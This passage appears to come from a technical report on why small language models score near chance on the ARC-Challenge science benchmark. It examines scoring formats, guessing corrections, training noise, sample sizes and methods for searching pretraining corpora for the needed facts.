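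The retrieval solver, which is not a language model, provides the most direct evidence that wrong associations carry over from one corpus to another. Its score of 20.26% using the ARC Corpus is almost four standard errors below chance, although Clark and colleagues describe it as similar to random guessing. If the ARC Corpus had nothing in common with the web corpus used for filtering, the solver should have scored about 25%, as they say it would with a corpus of random strings. Their explanation is that some of the wrong options that had misled the solver in the web corpus also appeared in the ARC Corpus. A language model resembles the filters less closely than this solver does, so the effect on language models could be weaker.

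Another benchmark also provides evidence that attractive wrong options can mislead language models. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past, and its human question writers marked in advance the wrong answers they considered strongest. These wrong answers received a higher likelihood than the right answer about two-thirds of the time, compared with half expected by chance. Likelihood scoring can therefore produce results worse than chance, although these questions are very different from those in ARC.

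A rival explanation is the scoring method. Kim and colleagues report ARC-Challenge scores as plain accuracy, which favours short options. This would lower a model's score only if the right options tended to be longer than the wrong ones. The right options may well be longer, because exam writers often need extra words to make an answer strictly correct.

Answer length might explain part of the shortfall. The Arkios model of Regmi and colleagues scored 2.5 points higher when they corrected for length. The same gain would raise the 17.83% score to about 20.3%, which is still below the guessing range. But the 2.5 points come from one model, which scored well above chance, and the effect could be larger for a weaker one. Length cannot explain the retrieval solver's 20.26% in the same way, because that program doesn't add up the log-probabilities of tokens.

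An evaluator can distinguish between the two explanations without training anything. They can report both plain and length-normalised accuracy, as *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) does for ARC-Easy. If the length-normalised score returns to 25%, length was probably the main cause. They can also score a program that always picks the shortest option. If it also gets about 18%, a preference for short options would be enough to explain the result. If it gets 25%, length is an unlikely cause, and the association explanation becomes more plausible.

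### Correcting for guessing

Examiners have long corrected multiple-choice scores for lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and gets a share *g* of the others right. Its score *S* is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, and solving for *k* gives:

$$k = \frac{S - g}{1 - g}$$

The usual correction sets *g*, the chance of a correct guess, at 25%. A score of 26.8% then implies that the model answered about 2% of the questions (28) from knowledge. If attractive wrong options reduce *g* to 18%, the same score implies about 11% (126 questions). For the model that scored 17.83%, the usual correction gives an impossible −9.6%, so the assumption of random guessing fails for that model.

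The table shows how much the result for a score of 26.8% depends on *g*. The last column uses the earlier formula for a perfect reasoner that needs four facts per question.

| Share of unknown questions answered correctly (*g*) | Share of questions known (*k*) | Share of facts known by a perfect reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.4% | 39% |
| 22% | 6.2% | 50% |
| 20% | 8.5% | 54% |
| 18% | 10.7% | 57% |
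| 15% | 13.9% | 61% |

The right value of *g* for the 3.36-billion-parameter model is uncertain. The five smaller models that Kim and colleagues trained on samples of the same corpus averaged 20.4%. If those models had learned none of the answers and wrong options mislead the larger model just as often, the larger model has learned about 8% of the answers. The small models had probably learned a few, in which case the true *g* is lower and *k* is higher. But wrong options may also mislead the larger model less often, which would make *g* higher and *k* lower.

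The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion of the first check. A score of 26.79% is only 1.4 standard errors above random guessing, which is no sign of knowledge, but nearly eight standard errors above a baseline of 18%, which is a clear sign of it. However, *g* is not necessarily low for every small model. Ruling out wrong options can also push *g* above 25%, and the usual correction then overstates the model's knowledge.

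Clark and colleagues quote a Challenge question about why a bicycle moves faster on a smooth road than on a rough one. The options are less gravity, more gravity, less friction and more friction. A model that associates rough roads with friction can rule out both gravity options and then has an even chance, without knowing whether friction slows a bicycle down. On another question, the same kind of association might lead it to a wrong answer. The value of *g* is an average over both kinds of question and cannot be determined from the total score. To estimate it, an evaluator would have to measure how often the model correctly answers questions whose facts it demonstrably lacks.

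### The contrast with ARC-Easy

The Easy set is a useful comparison because its questions come from much the same exams as the Challenge questions and have a similar spread of grades. The 16 models with 402 million parameters that scored between 17.8% and 24.4% on ARC-Challenge scored between 43.0% and 57.0% on ARC-Easy. With 2,376 test questions, the standard error of guessing is 0.89 points, so even the lowest ARC-Easy score is about 20 standard errors above chance.

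The contrast between the two sets is evidence against the simplest coverage explanation, that the corpora contained almost no school science, because a model trained on such a corpus should do badly on both. It also makes it unlikely that the evaluators' scoring code was broken, provided that they used the same code for both sets.

A coverage gap could still affect the Challenge questions in particular. The retrieval solver failed on all of them, possibly because few web pages state the answers plainly. The facts behind these questions may therefore be rarer than those behind the Easy questions, even if the topics and grades are the same. The contrast between the two sets rules out a general lack of science knowledge, but particular facts may still be missing.

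Much of the small models' success on the Easy set may come from word association rather than from knowing the facts. The association solver scores 77.82% on that set, well above any of these models. The small models' scores therefore don't establish that they know the science but cannot reason with it.

By the earlier calculation about association, the OpenWebText model's score of 17.83% on ARC-Challenge is what we would expect if it followed the association solver on 31% of the questions and guessed on the others. If it did the same on the Easy questions, its expected score would be 41.5%, close to the 42.97% it scored. A model that knew no science beyond these associations could therefore have produced both results.

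The match could be a coincidence, and the calculation does not work as well for the other models. One of the C4 models scored 20.65% on ARC-Challenge, so the same reasoning predicts about 35% on ARC-Easy, but it scored 45.2%. That model has probably learned some of the answers, or useful associations that the filter did not catch. Association could account for most of the weakest model's success on ARC-Easy, but it doesn't seem to be enough to explain that of the stronger models.

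A program that doesn't reason can also show a gap between the two sets. The retrieval solver scored 62.55% on ARC-Easy when it searched the ARC Corpus, against 20.26% on ARC-Challenge. It used the same method and text for both sets, so the 42-point gap came from the questions and how well they matched the text. A language model's lower score on the Challenge set therefore doesn't measure how much reasoning it lacks. The answer options are also longer in the Challenge set, averaging 4.9 words compared with 3.7, so any penalty for length may account for some of the gap.

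### Noise from training

The standard error above accounts for luck in answering the questions but not for randomness in training. Training the same model again with different random starting values for its parameters, or with the documents in a different order, gives a slightly different score. The score also changes between checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that the ARC-Challenge accuracy of a model with about 1 billion parameters varied by 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of its training. The same training run could have produced a score just inside or just outside the guessing range, depending on where the developer stopped.

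They compare this noise with the differences between models that a developer wants to detect. The signal is the difference between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar amounts of computing power, divided by the group's average score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last *n* checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores. The signal-to-noise ratio is:

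$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\max_{j,k} |m_j - m_k| \,/\, \bar{m}}{s_n \,/\, \bar{c}}$$

Here *m<sub>j</sub>* and *m<sub>k</sub>* are the final scores of any two models in the group, and *m̄* is the group's average. *s<sub>n</sub>* is the standard deviation of the checkpoint scores, and *c̄* is their average.

For 25 models of about 1 billion parameters, each trained on a different corpus, the ratio for ARC-Challenge accuracy was 6.6. If the averages are similar, the gap between the best and worst models is about 6.6 times the standard deviation between checkpoints, which is enough to tell those two apart. But neighbouring models are on average only about a quarter of a standard deviation apart, so their order is mostly noise. The ratio for ARC-Easy accuracy was 21.0, about three times as high.

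The ratio improves a great deal when models are scored in bits per byte, which is the negative log-likelihood of the right answer, in bits, divided by the length of its text in bytes. This measure falls as the model gives the right answer a higher probability, even if the model still ranks a wrong option first. Using it on the same models, Heineman and colleagues found a ratio of 44.8 for ARC-Challenge. They also tested whether the scores of models with 150 million parameters could predict which of two corpora would produce the better model at 1 billion. The prediction was correct for 83.3% of the pairs when the models were scored by accuracy, and for 95.0% with bits per byte. The measure has a drawback for interpreting a near-chance score, because it has no chance level and a model may improve simply by getting used to the wording of the answers.

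Training a model many times to measure the noise takes a lot of compute. Heineman and colleagues trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting values and another ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these runs also varied more between the last checkpoints of a single run, with *R*² values of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order. Developers can therefore roughly estimate the noise from checkpoints they already have, if they have enough of them. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, five checkpoints gave an estimate within 20% of the ARC-Challenge noise only 44% of the time, compared with 98% for twenty.

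The choice of documents adds further variation. In the 16 runs by Kim and colleagues, drawing a different sample from the same corpus changed ARC-Challenge scores by 0.9 to 1.2 points. This is small compared with the OpenWebText model's 7-point shortfall, but it matters for a model near either end of the guessing range.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Developers often compare two small models that differ by a couple of points, and 1,172 questions are too few for this. Suppose one model's true score is 25% and the other's is 27%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator who treats the two scores as independent needs:

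$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(0.25 \times 0.75 + 0.27 \times 0.73)}{0.02^2} \approx 7{,}500$$

The required number of questions is more than six times the size of the test set and nearly three times the total number of Challenge questions. By the same calculation, a test with 1,172 questions can reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more.

Comparing the models question by question helps, because only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong show which is better. If these make up 20% of the test, the evaluator needs about 3,900 questions to detect a two-point difference, and if they make up 10%, about 2,000. The existing test set is large enough only if they make up no more than about 6%. Two models that make the same mistakes might come close to 6%, but models that mostly guess would differ on far more questions.

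Adding questions does not reduce the random variation in scores that comes from training. When Heineman and colleagues tried benchmarks of different sizes, they found that the gains in signal-to-noise ratio became small for some benchmarks after about 1,000 questions. Averaging a model's last few checkpoints takes little compute and helped on many benchmarks, but not on ARC-Challenge accuracy. When they averaged the last five checkpoints of both the small and the large models, the share of corpus pairs that models with 60 million parameters ranked correctly went from 82.9% to 82.0%. A developer who wants to show that a change to the corpus raises the score on this test by two points therefore needs several training runs of each version as well as more questions.

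## Ruling out the question format

A model can have the facts and the reasoning for a question and still get it wrong because of how the evaluator asks it. Evaluators use two main formats for ARC-Challenge, separate and joint scoring, and many small models do much better in one than in the other. It makes sense to try both before looking for missing facts, because this requires no training and little computing time.

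### One question, three different answers

*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on 22 models. One of its examples is an ARC question, "Which factor will most likely cause a person to develop a fever?" In separate scoring, the model never sees the four options side by side. The table uses invented log-likelihoods for the options.

| Option | Characters | After the question | Per character | After "Answer:" alone | Gain from the question |
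|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a leg muscle relaxing after exercise | 36 | −30.0 | −0.83 | −32.0 | 2.0 |
| a bacterial population in the bloodstream | 41 | −25.0 | −0.61 | −33.0 | 8.0 |
| several viral particles on the skin | 35 | −21.0 | −0.60 | −25.0 | 4.0 |
| carbohydrates being digested in the stomach | 43 | −24.5 | −0.57 | −27.5 | 3.0 |

Both scoring methods give a wrong answer. Plain accuracy selects the viral particles, the shortest option, while length-normalised accuracy selects the carbohydrates, a long option with predictable wording.

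A third method corrects for how likely each option is without the question. The evaluator measures the option's likelihood after a neutral prompt *u*, usually just the word "Answer:", and subtracts it:

$$\log P(a \mid q) - \log P(a \mid u) = \log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid u)}$$

"A bacterial population in the bloodstream" is an unlikely phrase in most contexts, but the question raises its log-likelihood by 8.0, making it about 3,000 times as likely. The question makes the viral particles answer only 55 times as likely, so this method picks the right answer. The method is a form of pointwise mutual information, which the word-association filter also uses, but it uses the model's probabilities for whole phrases instead of word counts.

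In joint scoring, the prompt lists all four options, labeled A to D, and ends with "Answer:". The evaluator compares the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. Each letter is normally a single token, so the scores need no length correction.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, proposed a standard for these choices after testing 15 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The prompts contained five worked examples. These are the ARC-Challenge scores of seven of the models, in per cent:

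| Model | Plain | Per character | Per token | Corrected for prior likelihood | Joint scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 26.1 | 28.4 | 29.0 | 31.4 | 24.1 |
| OLMo-1B | 32.9 | 34.4 | 34.7 | 38.6 | 25.3 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 31.5 | 34.1 | 32.2 | 38.1 | 26.4 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 42.2 | 44.3 | 44.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 41.6 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 49.7 | 27.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.0 | 46.4 | 27.2 |
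| OLMo-7B-0424 | 45.5 | 49.3 | 48.5 | 51.2 | 66.9 |

Pythia-1B's plain accuracy is within the range expected from guessing, but ranking the answers to the same questions with a correction for prior likelihood puts it five standard errors above chance. Kim and colleagues' score of 26.79% is also plain accuracy, so the same correction might raise it similarly.

Correcting for prior likelihood gave ten of the 15 models their best separate score on ARC-Challenge. Gu and colleagues made it the standard for this test because the options often contain words that a model is unlikely to produce. The correction lowers scores on ARC-Easy. The average gap between the Easy and Challenge sets is 31 points when the evaluator divides by character count and 21 points with the correction, so anyone comparing the two sets has to use the same method for both.

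Small changes in wording seem to matter much less. Gu and colleagues changed the punctuation and labels in their prompts, replaced three of the five worked examples, or did both. For five models on ARC-Easy and two other tests, averaging over these versions changed no score by more than 1.4 points.

### Questions that need the other options

Some questions make little sense without their options. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) gives the example "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" A puppy is the right answer if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if they include a horse. When each option is scored separately, the prompt doesn't include the animals the puppy should be compared with. By contrast, someone asked which item contains only a solution can reject a jar of pickles without knowing the other options.

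Borchmann's 2025 conference paper, *ARC 'Challenge' Is Not That Challenging*, estimates that 31% of the Challenge questions and 21% of the Easy questions are hard to answer without seeing the other options. When the prompt listed the options, Llama 3.1 70B's score on ARC-Challenge rose from 64% to 93%. The paper concludes that the set had seemed difficult mainly because of how evaluators tested models on it.

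The 31% is less certain than the change in scores because it comes from a language model's judgement. Borchmann had GPT-4o classify the questions in batches of 20, with examples of both kinds in the prompt. The paper describes no check by people, and one of the examples contradicts itself. The example, about what happens to rock that touches an igneous intrusion, is labelled "unanswerable", but the reason given is that one can easily verify each option.

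The category is also broad. GPT-4o put "Which best describes the structure of an atom?" in it, on the grounds that finding the best description requires comparing all of them. But a model that has learned about atoms may well give the correct description the highest likelihood without seeing the others. Another example asks which tool is best for seeing the cells in an oak leaf, and "microscope" is a likely continuation even without the alternatives. So the 31% is not the share of questions on which separate scoring forces a model to guess.

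Even if it were, it would not explain the whole change for Llama 3.1 70B. If the model guessed on 31% of the questions and got 93% of the others right, it would score about 72%, which leaves another 8 points to explain. Length and unusual wording may account for some of them.

These questions can only slightly lower the score of a small model near chance. If a model has to guess on 31% of the questions, its lead over chance shrinks by 31%. A model that scores 27.5%, the top of the guessing range, would have scored about 28.6% without having to guess on these questions, if it does equally well on both kinds of question. Separate scoring can understate a model's ability much more in other ways. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 33.7% with separate scoring and 62.8% with joint scoring.

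### Models that can't connect a letter with an option

Borchmann recommends joint scoring for nearly all multiple-choice tests. This is good advice for strong models, but the paper lists scores only for models with at least 6 billion parameters. Many smaller models, and some larger ones, score at chance with joint scoring but much better when the evaluator scores each option separately.

Eight of the 15 models that Gu and colleagues tested scored between 24.1% and 28.1% on ARC-Challenge with joint scoring, compared with 31.4% to 49.7% with separate scoring. The gap was wider on ARC-Easy, where the same eight models scored 24.0% to 27.5% with joint scoring and 63.4% to 80.6% with separate scoring. A model that ranks the right option first on 80% of the Easy questions almost certainly has some knowledge of school science.

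To answer with a letter, a model has to work out which option is best, find the letter next to it and give that letter a high probability. Suppose it would choose the right option with probability *s*, and connects its choice with the right letter with probability λ. If it otherwise picks a letter at random, its joint score is:

$$S_{\text{joint}} = \lambda s + \tfrac{1}{4}(1 - \lambda)$$

Falcon-7B scored 49.7% with separate scoring and 27.2% with joint scoring. If its separate score is a fair estimate of *s*, λ is only about 9%. A weaker model can score in the guessing range with a much less serious problem. If *s* is 31.4%, as for Pythia-1B, a model that finds the right letter a third of the time scores about 27.1%.

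A model may prefer one letter rather than pick at random. If it always answers "B", it still scores about 25%, because the right answers are spread fairly evenly over the letters. The evaluator's code may also score a different token from the one in the answer list, because most tokenisers treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens. Gu and colleagues avoid this by putting a space before each letter in the list.

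Letting the model write its answer creates a similar problem. *Steerable by Design* (2026) reports that earlier versions of its 3-billion-parameter model replied with whole paragraphs containing the right answer, although the prompt asked for a single letter. A program that looks only for a letter would mark these replies wrong.

*Correct but Unselectable* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies small models that write several candidate answers, from which a fixed program selects one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, repairing incomplete or badly formatted candidates raised accuracy from 5.6% to 19.2%. Some repairs involved generating more text, so not all of the gain came from formatting. But 5.6% is far below the 25% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the program could not use many of the answers. Evaluators who see such a score should read the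 replies before drawing conclusions about the model.

### When the skill appears

The amount of training models need to learn to answer with letters varies widely. Gu and colleagues followed OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Its joint score stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, though its separate score was already informative before then. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that a much smaller model exceeded chance on MMLU with joint scoring only after 6 trillion tokens, about 15 times as many. By then its separate score had levelled off.

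Later work on small models fits this pattern. According to *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), models with fewer than about 1.5 to 2 billion parameters often struggle with the letter format, although longer training helps. *IronLLM* (2026) compared two runs early in training. With separate scoring, their curves were smooth and easy to tell apart, but with joint scoring they crossed repeatedly and stayed near 25%.

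A model can therefore do reasonably well on ARC-Challenge and still score near chance on another test. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) reports that SmolLM2-360M scored 38.1% on ARC-Challenge by length-normalised accuracy, but 25.5% on MMLU without worked examples and 25.0% with five. MMLU is harder, which probably explains some of the difference. But evaluators almost always use joint scoring for MMLU, and this model had trained on only about 4 trillion tokens.

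Model size alone does not explain the joint scores. OLMo-7B and OLMo-7B-0424 are the same size, and their separate scores in the table differ by only 5 points, but their joint scores differ by 40. The newer version's pretraining data included instruction data, which may have taught the model the format, although the two corpora also differ in other ways. StableLM2-1.6B can also answer with letters, unlike the much larger Falcon-7B. StableLM2's developers had rewritten some of its training text to resemble question answering.

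Training a model to follow instructions can have the same effect. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 54.6% on ARC-Challenge with joint scoring, compared with 44.3% for the original. With separate scoring, the two versions were nearly identical, at 35.9% and 35.5%. This suggests the tuning improved how the model handled the listed options without teaching it much science. Tuning does not always help, since Qwen3-0.6B scored almost 11 points lower than its base version with joint scoring.

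A model that has the skill can lose it when the prompt changes. The original Llama-3.2-1B fell from 44.3% to 35.0% when the prompt included one randomly chosen worked example, and to 32.5% with ten. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible ending for an everyday scene, a Mistral base model with 24 billion parameters scored 25.2% with joint scoring and no examples, and 74.6% with one example. A good joint score on one test therefore doesn't prove that a model can handle letters on another.

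### Giving every model the same practice

Another approach is to teach all models the format before comparing them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) did this with 56 models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They use "training on the test task" to mean any practice that brings training closer to a test, such as adding exam-style questions to the pretraining corpus. This does not require the actual test questions.

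They first compared models from before and after November 2023, when developers began to describe such practices more often. For the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU. The researchers then fine-tuned every model for three passes on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. After this, the newer models no longer had a significant advantage.

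On ARC-Challenge, the older and newer models differed by only 0.1 points when each answer was scored separately. The newer models led by 12 points when the answers were scored jointly, but after fine-tuning the difference was 1.4 points and not statistically significant. The newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice questions without learning more science for the same compute.

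Before fine-tuning, every Pythia model scored close to chance on MMLU, whatever its size. After fine-tuning, their scores rose with compute much as those of other model families did. Older models began to exceed chance at roughly the compute used to train Pythia-6.9B before fine-tuning, but at about the compute used for Pythia-410M after fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions.

Fine-tuning separates unfamiliarity with the format from problems that practice can't quickly fix. If a model scores clearly above chance after learning to answer with letters, its original score was poor evidence that it could not reason. But training on a set of 100,000 exam questions may also teach the model facts that help on the test, especially if the set includes ARC's own training questions, which come from the same exams as the test questions. The model may also learn the habits of exam writers, such as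 making the right answer longer or more carefully worded.

Older models improved much more than newer ones after practising on the same questions, which suggests that facts were not the main cause of the gains. The difference is easier to explain if the newer models already knew the format, though they might also have seen more of the facts, or even the same questions, during pretraining.

An evaluator can reduce this problem by using practice questions that contain their own answers. *Steerable by Design* describes training data of this kind, in which a prompt lists several labelled options, repeats the text of one and asks for its label. A model can learn from such questions to connect letters with options without learning any science. As a further check, the evaluator can measure the separate score before and after the practice. If it rises as much as the joint score, the practice probably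 taught more than the use of letters.

The practice questions also have to match the test's format. On MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU with ten options per question, fine-tuning reduced the newer models' lead only from 3.6 to 2.4 points. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that most practice questions had four options, so the models had little training in using the later letters.

### A protocol for checking the format

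The evaluator should use all 1,172 test questions throughout and save the result for each question. The cheapest checks come first:

1. Score the options separately, using the five OLMES worked examples. Report plain accuracy, length-normalised accuracy and accuracy corrected for prior likelihood, but decide in advance that the last of these is the main result.
2. Run joint scoring with the same examples, then repeat it three times with the options rotated, so that each option appears once under every letter. Count how often the model chooses each letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that small models have a particularly strong tendency to choose A.
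3. Repeat both formats without worked examples, since these can lower a small model's joint score.
4. Test the use of letters directly. List the options of each ARC question, repeat the text of one of them and ask for its letter. The model needs no science for this, so a score near 25% means that it can't use the format.
5. Run ARC-Easy in both formats. A high separate score and a joint score near 25% point to the same problem.
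6. If the model fails the letter test and its separate score is also near chance, fine-tune it on letter questions that contain their own answers. Then repeat the first two steps.

Choosing the main result in advance matters because each extra score is another chance to exceed the guessing range by luck. Gu and colleagues report the better of the separate and joint scores, which is reasonable for comparing models of very different strength. But a guesser has a 2.5% chance of scoring above the range on any one measure, and with five measures the chance of doing so at least once could be as high as 12%. A model that scores just above 27.5% on only one measure has therefore not clearly done better than guessing.

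| Separate score, corrected for prior likelihood | Joint score | Letter test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above chance | Near chance | Fails | The model cannot use letters, so the separate score is the better measure |
| Above chance, with plain accuracy near or below chance | Any | Any | Option length or unusual wording lowered the plain score |
| Near chance | Above chance | Passes | Separate scoring hid what the model can do |
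| Near chance | Near chance | Fails | The joint score says little, and the model needs practice with letters before another test |
| Near chance | Near chance | Passes | The format is unlikely to be the main cause |

If the model passes the letter test but scores near chance in the joint format and higher in the separate format, the letters are probably not the problem. The model may have trouble comparing four options in one prompt, or the worked examples may be hurting its performance, which the third step can reveal. The evaluator has good reason to start looking for missing facts only if the model stays near chance in both formats and passes the letter test, after practice if necessary.

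## Searching the corpus for the facts and judging whether the model could have learned them

An evaluator who suspects that a model lacks the science facts can search its pretraining corpus for them, if the developer has released it. For the fact about luster, there are five things to check, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. The word "luster" occurs. This shows very little, since the page may be about an actor whose career has lost its luster.
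2. "Luster" and "mineral" occur together. "Geologists record luster, streak and hardness for each mineral" would count, although it doesn't explain what luster is.
3. A passage states the fact, for example "Luster is the way a mineral's surface reflects light."
4. Many passages state the fact, in varied wording.
5. The model has retained the fact and can use it when a question puts it in new words.

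Four large web corpora contain nearly all the words in the ARC questions, so missing words rarely explain a failure. If a model doesn't know a fact that a question requires, finding too few passages that state it suggests a gap in the corpus's coverage, while finding plenty suggests that the model failed to learn it.

### Counting exact phrases

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe a search engine that counts how often any sequence of tokens appears in a corpus. It relies on a suffix array, which is a sorted list of every position in the text. Take a corpus that consists of "quartz has luster and pyrite has luster". Each of its seven words begins a stretch of text that runs to the end, and in alphabetical order these stretches are:

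- and pyrite has luster
- has luster
- has luster and pyrite has luster
- luster
- luster and pyrite has luster
- pyrite has luster
- quartz has luster and pyrite has luster

The two stretches that begin with "has luster" are next to each other in the list, as all occurrences of any phrase must be. To count a phrase, the program finds the first and last entries that begin with it. Each step halves the part of the list left to search, so searching 1.4 trillion entries takes about 40 steps.

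An index of that size takes up about 10 terabytes and took two days to build on one large computer, but a count then takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Liu and colleagues indexed four open corpora (Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4) and put a search page online. The engine can also find documents that match a combination of phrases, such as "mineral" with either "luster" or the British spelling "lustre". It can therefore check whether words or pairs of terms appear, but not whether a passage explains anything.

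*OLMoTrace* uses the same kind of index in the opposite direction, starting from something a model has written. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, trace the replies of OLMo models to 4.6 trillion tokens of training data in about 4.5 seconds each. The program goes through five steps:

1. It finds every longest stretch of the reply that appears word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
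2. It keeps the stretches made up of the most unusual combinations of words, up to about 5% of the number of tokens in the reply.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and duplicate documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how well they match the whole conversation.

An evaluator could use OLMoTrace to look for the source of a small model's mistaken claim about minerals. It is less useful for showing that a fact is absent from the corpus, because it searches only for text the model has written. A matching document may also be irrelevant. A human expert rated the top document for 98 replies, and the average was 1.90 on a scale from 0 to 3. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of a reply or as evidence that the reply is true.

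Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted a match, leaving short fragments that many documents shared. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked in the results. The wording of science facts varies at least as much as the variable names in code.

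### Ranking passages and judging them

Ranked retrieval doesn't need an exact phrase. The usual method, BM25, gives each document *D* a score for a query *Q*:

$$\mathrm{score}(D, Q) = \sum_{w \in Q} \mathrm{IDF}(w)\, \frac{f(w, D)\,(k + 1)}{f(w, D) + k\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|D|}{\bar{L}}\right)}$$

Here *f*(*w*, *D*) is the number of times the word *w* appears in document *D*, |*D*| is the document's length and *L̄* is the average document length. IDF(*w*) is larger for rare words, so a match on "luster" adds more to the score than a match on "surface". The constants *k* and *b* limit how much a document gains from repeating a word or from being long. A document can score well without containing the whole query, but the score depends on shared words, so a person or a model has to read the results.

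Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, used a language model, Qwen3-8B, for this. They studied nanochat, a family of small models pretrained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of 97 million educational web documents. They took 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, which people had typed into Google, and 10,570 from SQuAD, which annotators had written about Wikipedia passages. For each question, they retrieved the 100 documents with the highest BM25 scores and kept those that contained the right answer as a string. They then gave Qwen3-8B the 256 words on either side of the answer and asked whether the passage answered the question.

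A question counted as "supported" if at least one document passed. String matching alone would have counted 73.9% of Natural Questions and 78.9% of SQuAD as supported. Filtering the passages with the language model lowered these figures to 66.2% and 70.9%, so about one match in ten was a coincidence. For example, one question asked who a Justin Bieber song was about, and the answer, Rihanna, appeared in a document about Icelandic musicians who had worked with her.

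### How much of its corpus nanochat had learned

A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters, given no passage in the prompt, correctly answered 19.6% of the supported questions in Natural Questions and 0.8% of the unsupported ones. On SQuAD, the figures were 11.4% and 1.5%. These gaps suggest the labels are mostly right, although questions about obscure subjects may also be harder for other reasons.

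The low scores on supported questions matter more for interpreting ARC. At least one document in the corpus answered each of these questions, but the model still got about four-fifths of those from Natural Questions wrong. Finding a fact in the corpus is therefore weak evidence that a small model knows it.

How often a fact appears in the corpus accounts for part of this. Gu, Jedidi and Lin sorted the supported questions into four groups by how many documents had passed (1 to 5, 6 to 20, 21 to 50, or more than 50). Most questions fell into the two lowest groups. For the larger models, accuracy without a passage more than doubled from the lowest group to the highest. They checked only 100 documents per question, so the highest group mixes facts that appear 60 times with facts that appear 60,000 times.

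The table shows exact-match accuracy, in per cent, for one model of each size.

| Questions and prompt | 0.56 billion | 1.9 billion | 2.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, supported, no passage | 0.4 | 19.6 | 25.0 |
| Natural Questions, supported, passage from the corpus | 2.2 | 46.8 | 50.3 |
| SQuAD, supported, no passage | 0.4 | 11.4 | 16.7 |
| SQuAD, supported, passage from the corpus | 2.1 | 46.5 | 51.2 |
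| SQuAD, supported, original Wikipedia passage | 8.6 | 67.2 | 72.1 |
| SQuAD, unsupported, original Wikipedia passage | 6.9 | 55.4 | 61.0 |

The models did better on supported questions even when the prompt contained the passage the question came from. For the 1.9-billion-parameter model, the lead was 11.8 points by exact match but only 4.8 points when a language model judged the answers. Much of the exact-match lead may therefore come from how the model worded its answers.

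Accuracy did not rise with frequency in the smallest model. Gu, Jedidi and Lin suggest that it lacked the capacity to memorize the facts, but this seems doubtful, because the model got almost everything wrong even when given a passage containing the answer, and copying an answer from a passage requires no stored facts. SmolLM2-360M and Ettin-400M are also smaller, yet they answered about 18% of the TriviaQA questions from memory. More likely, the 0.56-billion-parameter nanochat models could not handle this kind of prompt, in which case their scores are weak evidence of what they had stored.

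### An audit of the luster question

The NanoKnow procedure works best when the answer is a name or a date. Many ARC options are long phrases like "a bacterial population in the bloodstream", and a corpus may contain good explanations of fevers without containing that exact phrase.

The procedure runs into trouble even with the mineral question, which has a one-word answer. Suppose the search finds "Luster is the way a mineral's surface reflects light." The evaluator then uses a language model to judge whether this passage answers the exam question, which asks what someone can tell about a mineral by sight alone. A strict judge would reject the passage because it doesn't mention looking. A lenient judge would accept it by inferring that people can see reflected light, but that inference is the reasoning the question was meant to test.

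Searching for each fact separately avoids this problem. The passages in this table are invented but typical of school science pages.

| Fact | Exact phrase an evaluator might search for | Passage the search would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Luster is how a mineral's surface reflects light | "luster is the way" | "Pyrite shines like metal and talc looks pearly. Geologists call this quality luster." |
| Testing hardness means scratching the mineral | "scratch the mineral to test its hardness" | "If a steel nail leaves a mark, the sample is softer than steel." |
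| Finding mass takes a balance | "measure mass with a balance" | "Put the rock on the balance and write down the grams." |
| Finding weight takes a scale | "measure weight with a scale" | "Hang the rock from the spring and see how heavy it is." |

A corpus that contains all four passages, on four different websites, has everything needed to answer the question. But all four phrase searches would return no results, and so would a search for "luster can be determined just by looking". An evaluator who relied on exact matches would wrongly conclude that the corpus lacks the facts.

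Searching with the question and an answer option, as the retrieval solver did, is also a bad idea. That solver got every Challenge question wrong, so similar searches of a similar corpus will tend to bring up passages that favour the wrong options. A better audit goes like this:

1. Write down the facts before searching, using the WorldTree explanations for questions that have one.
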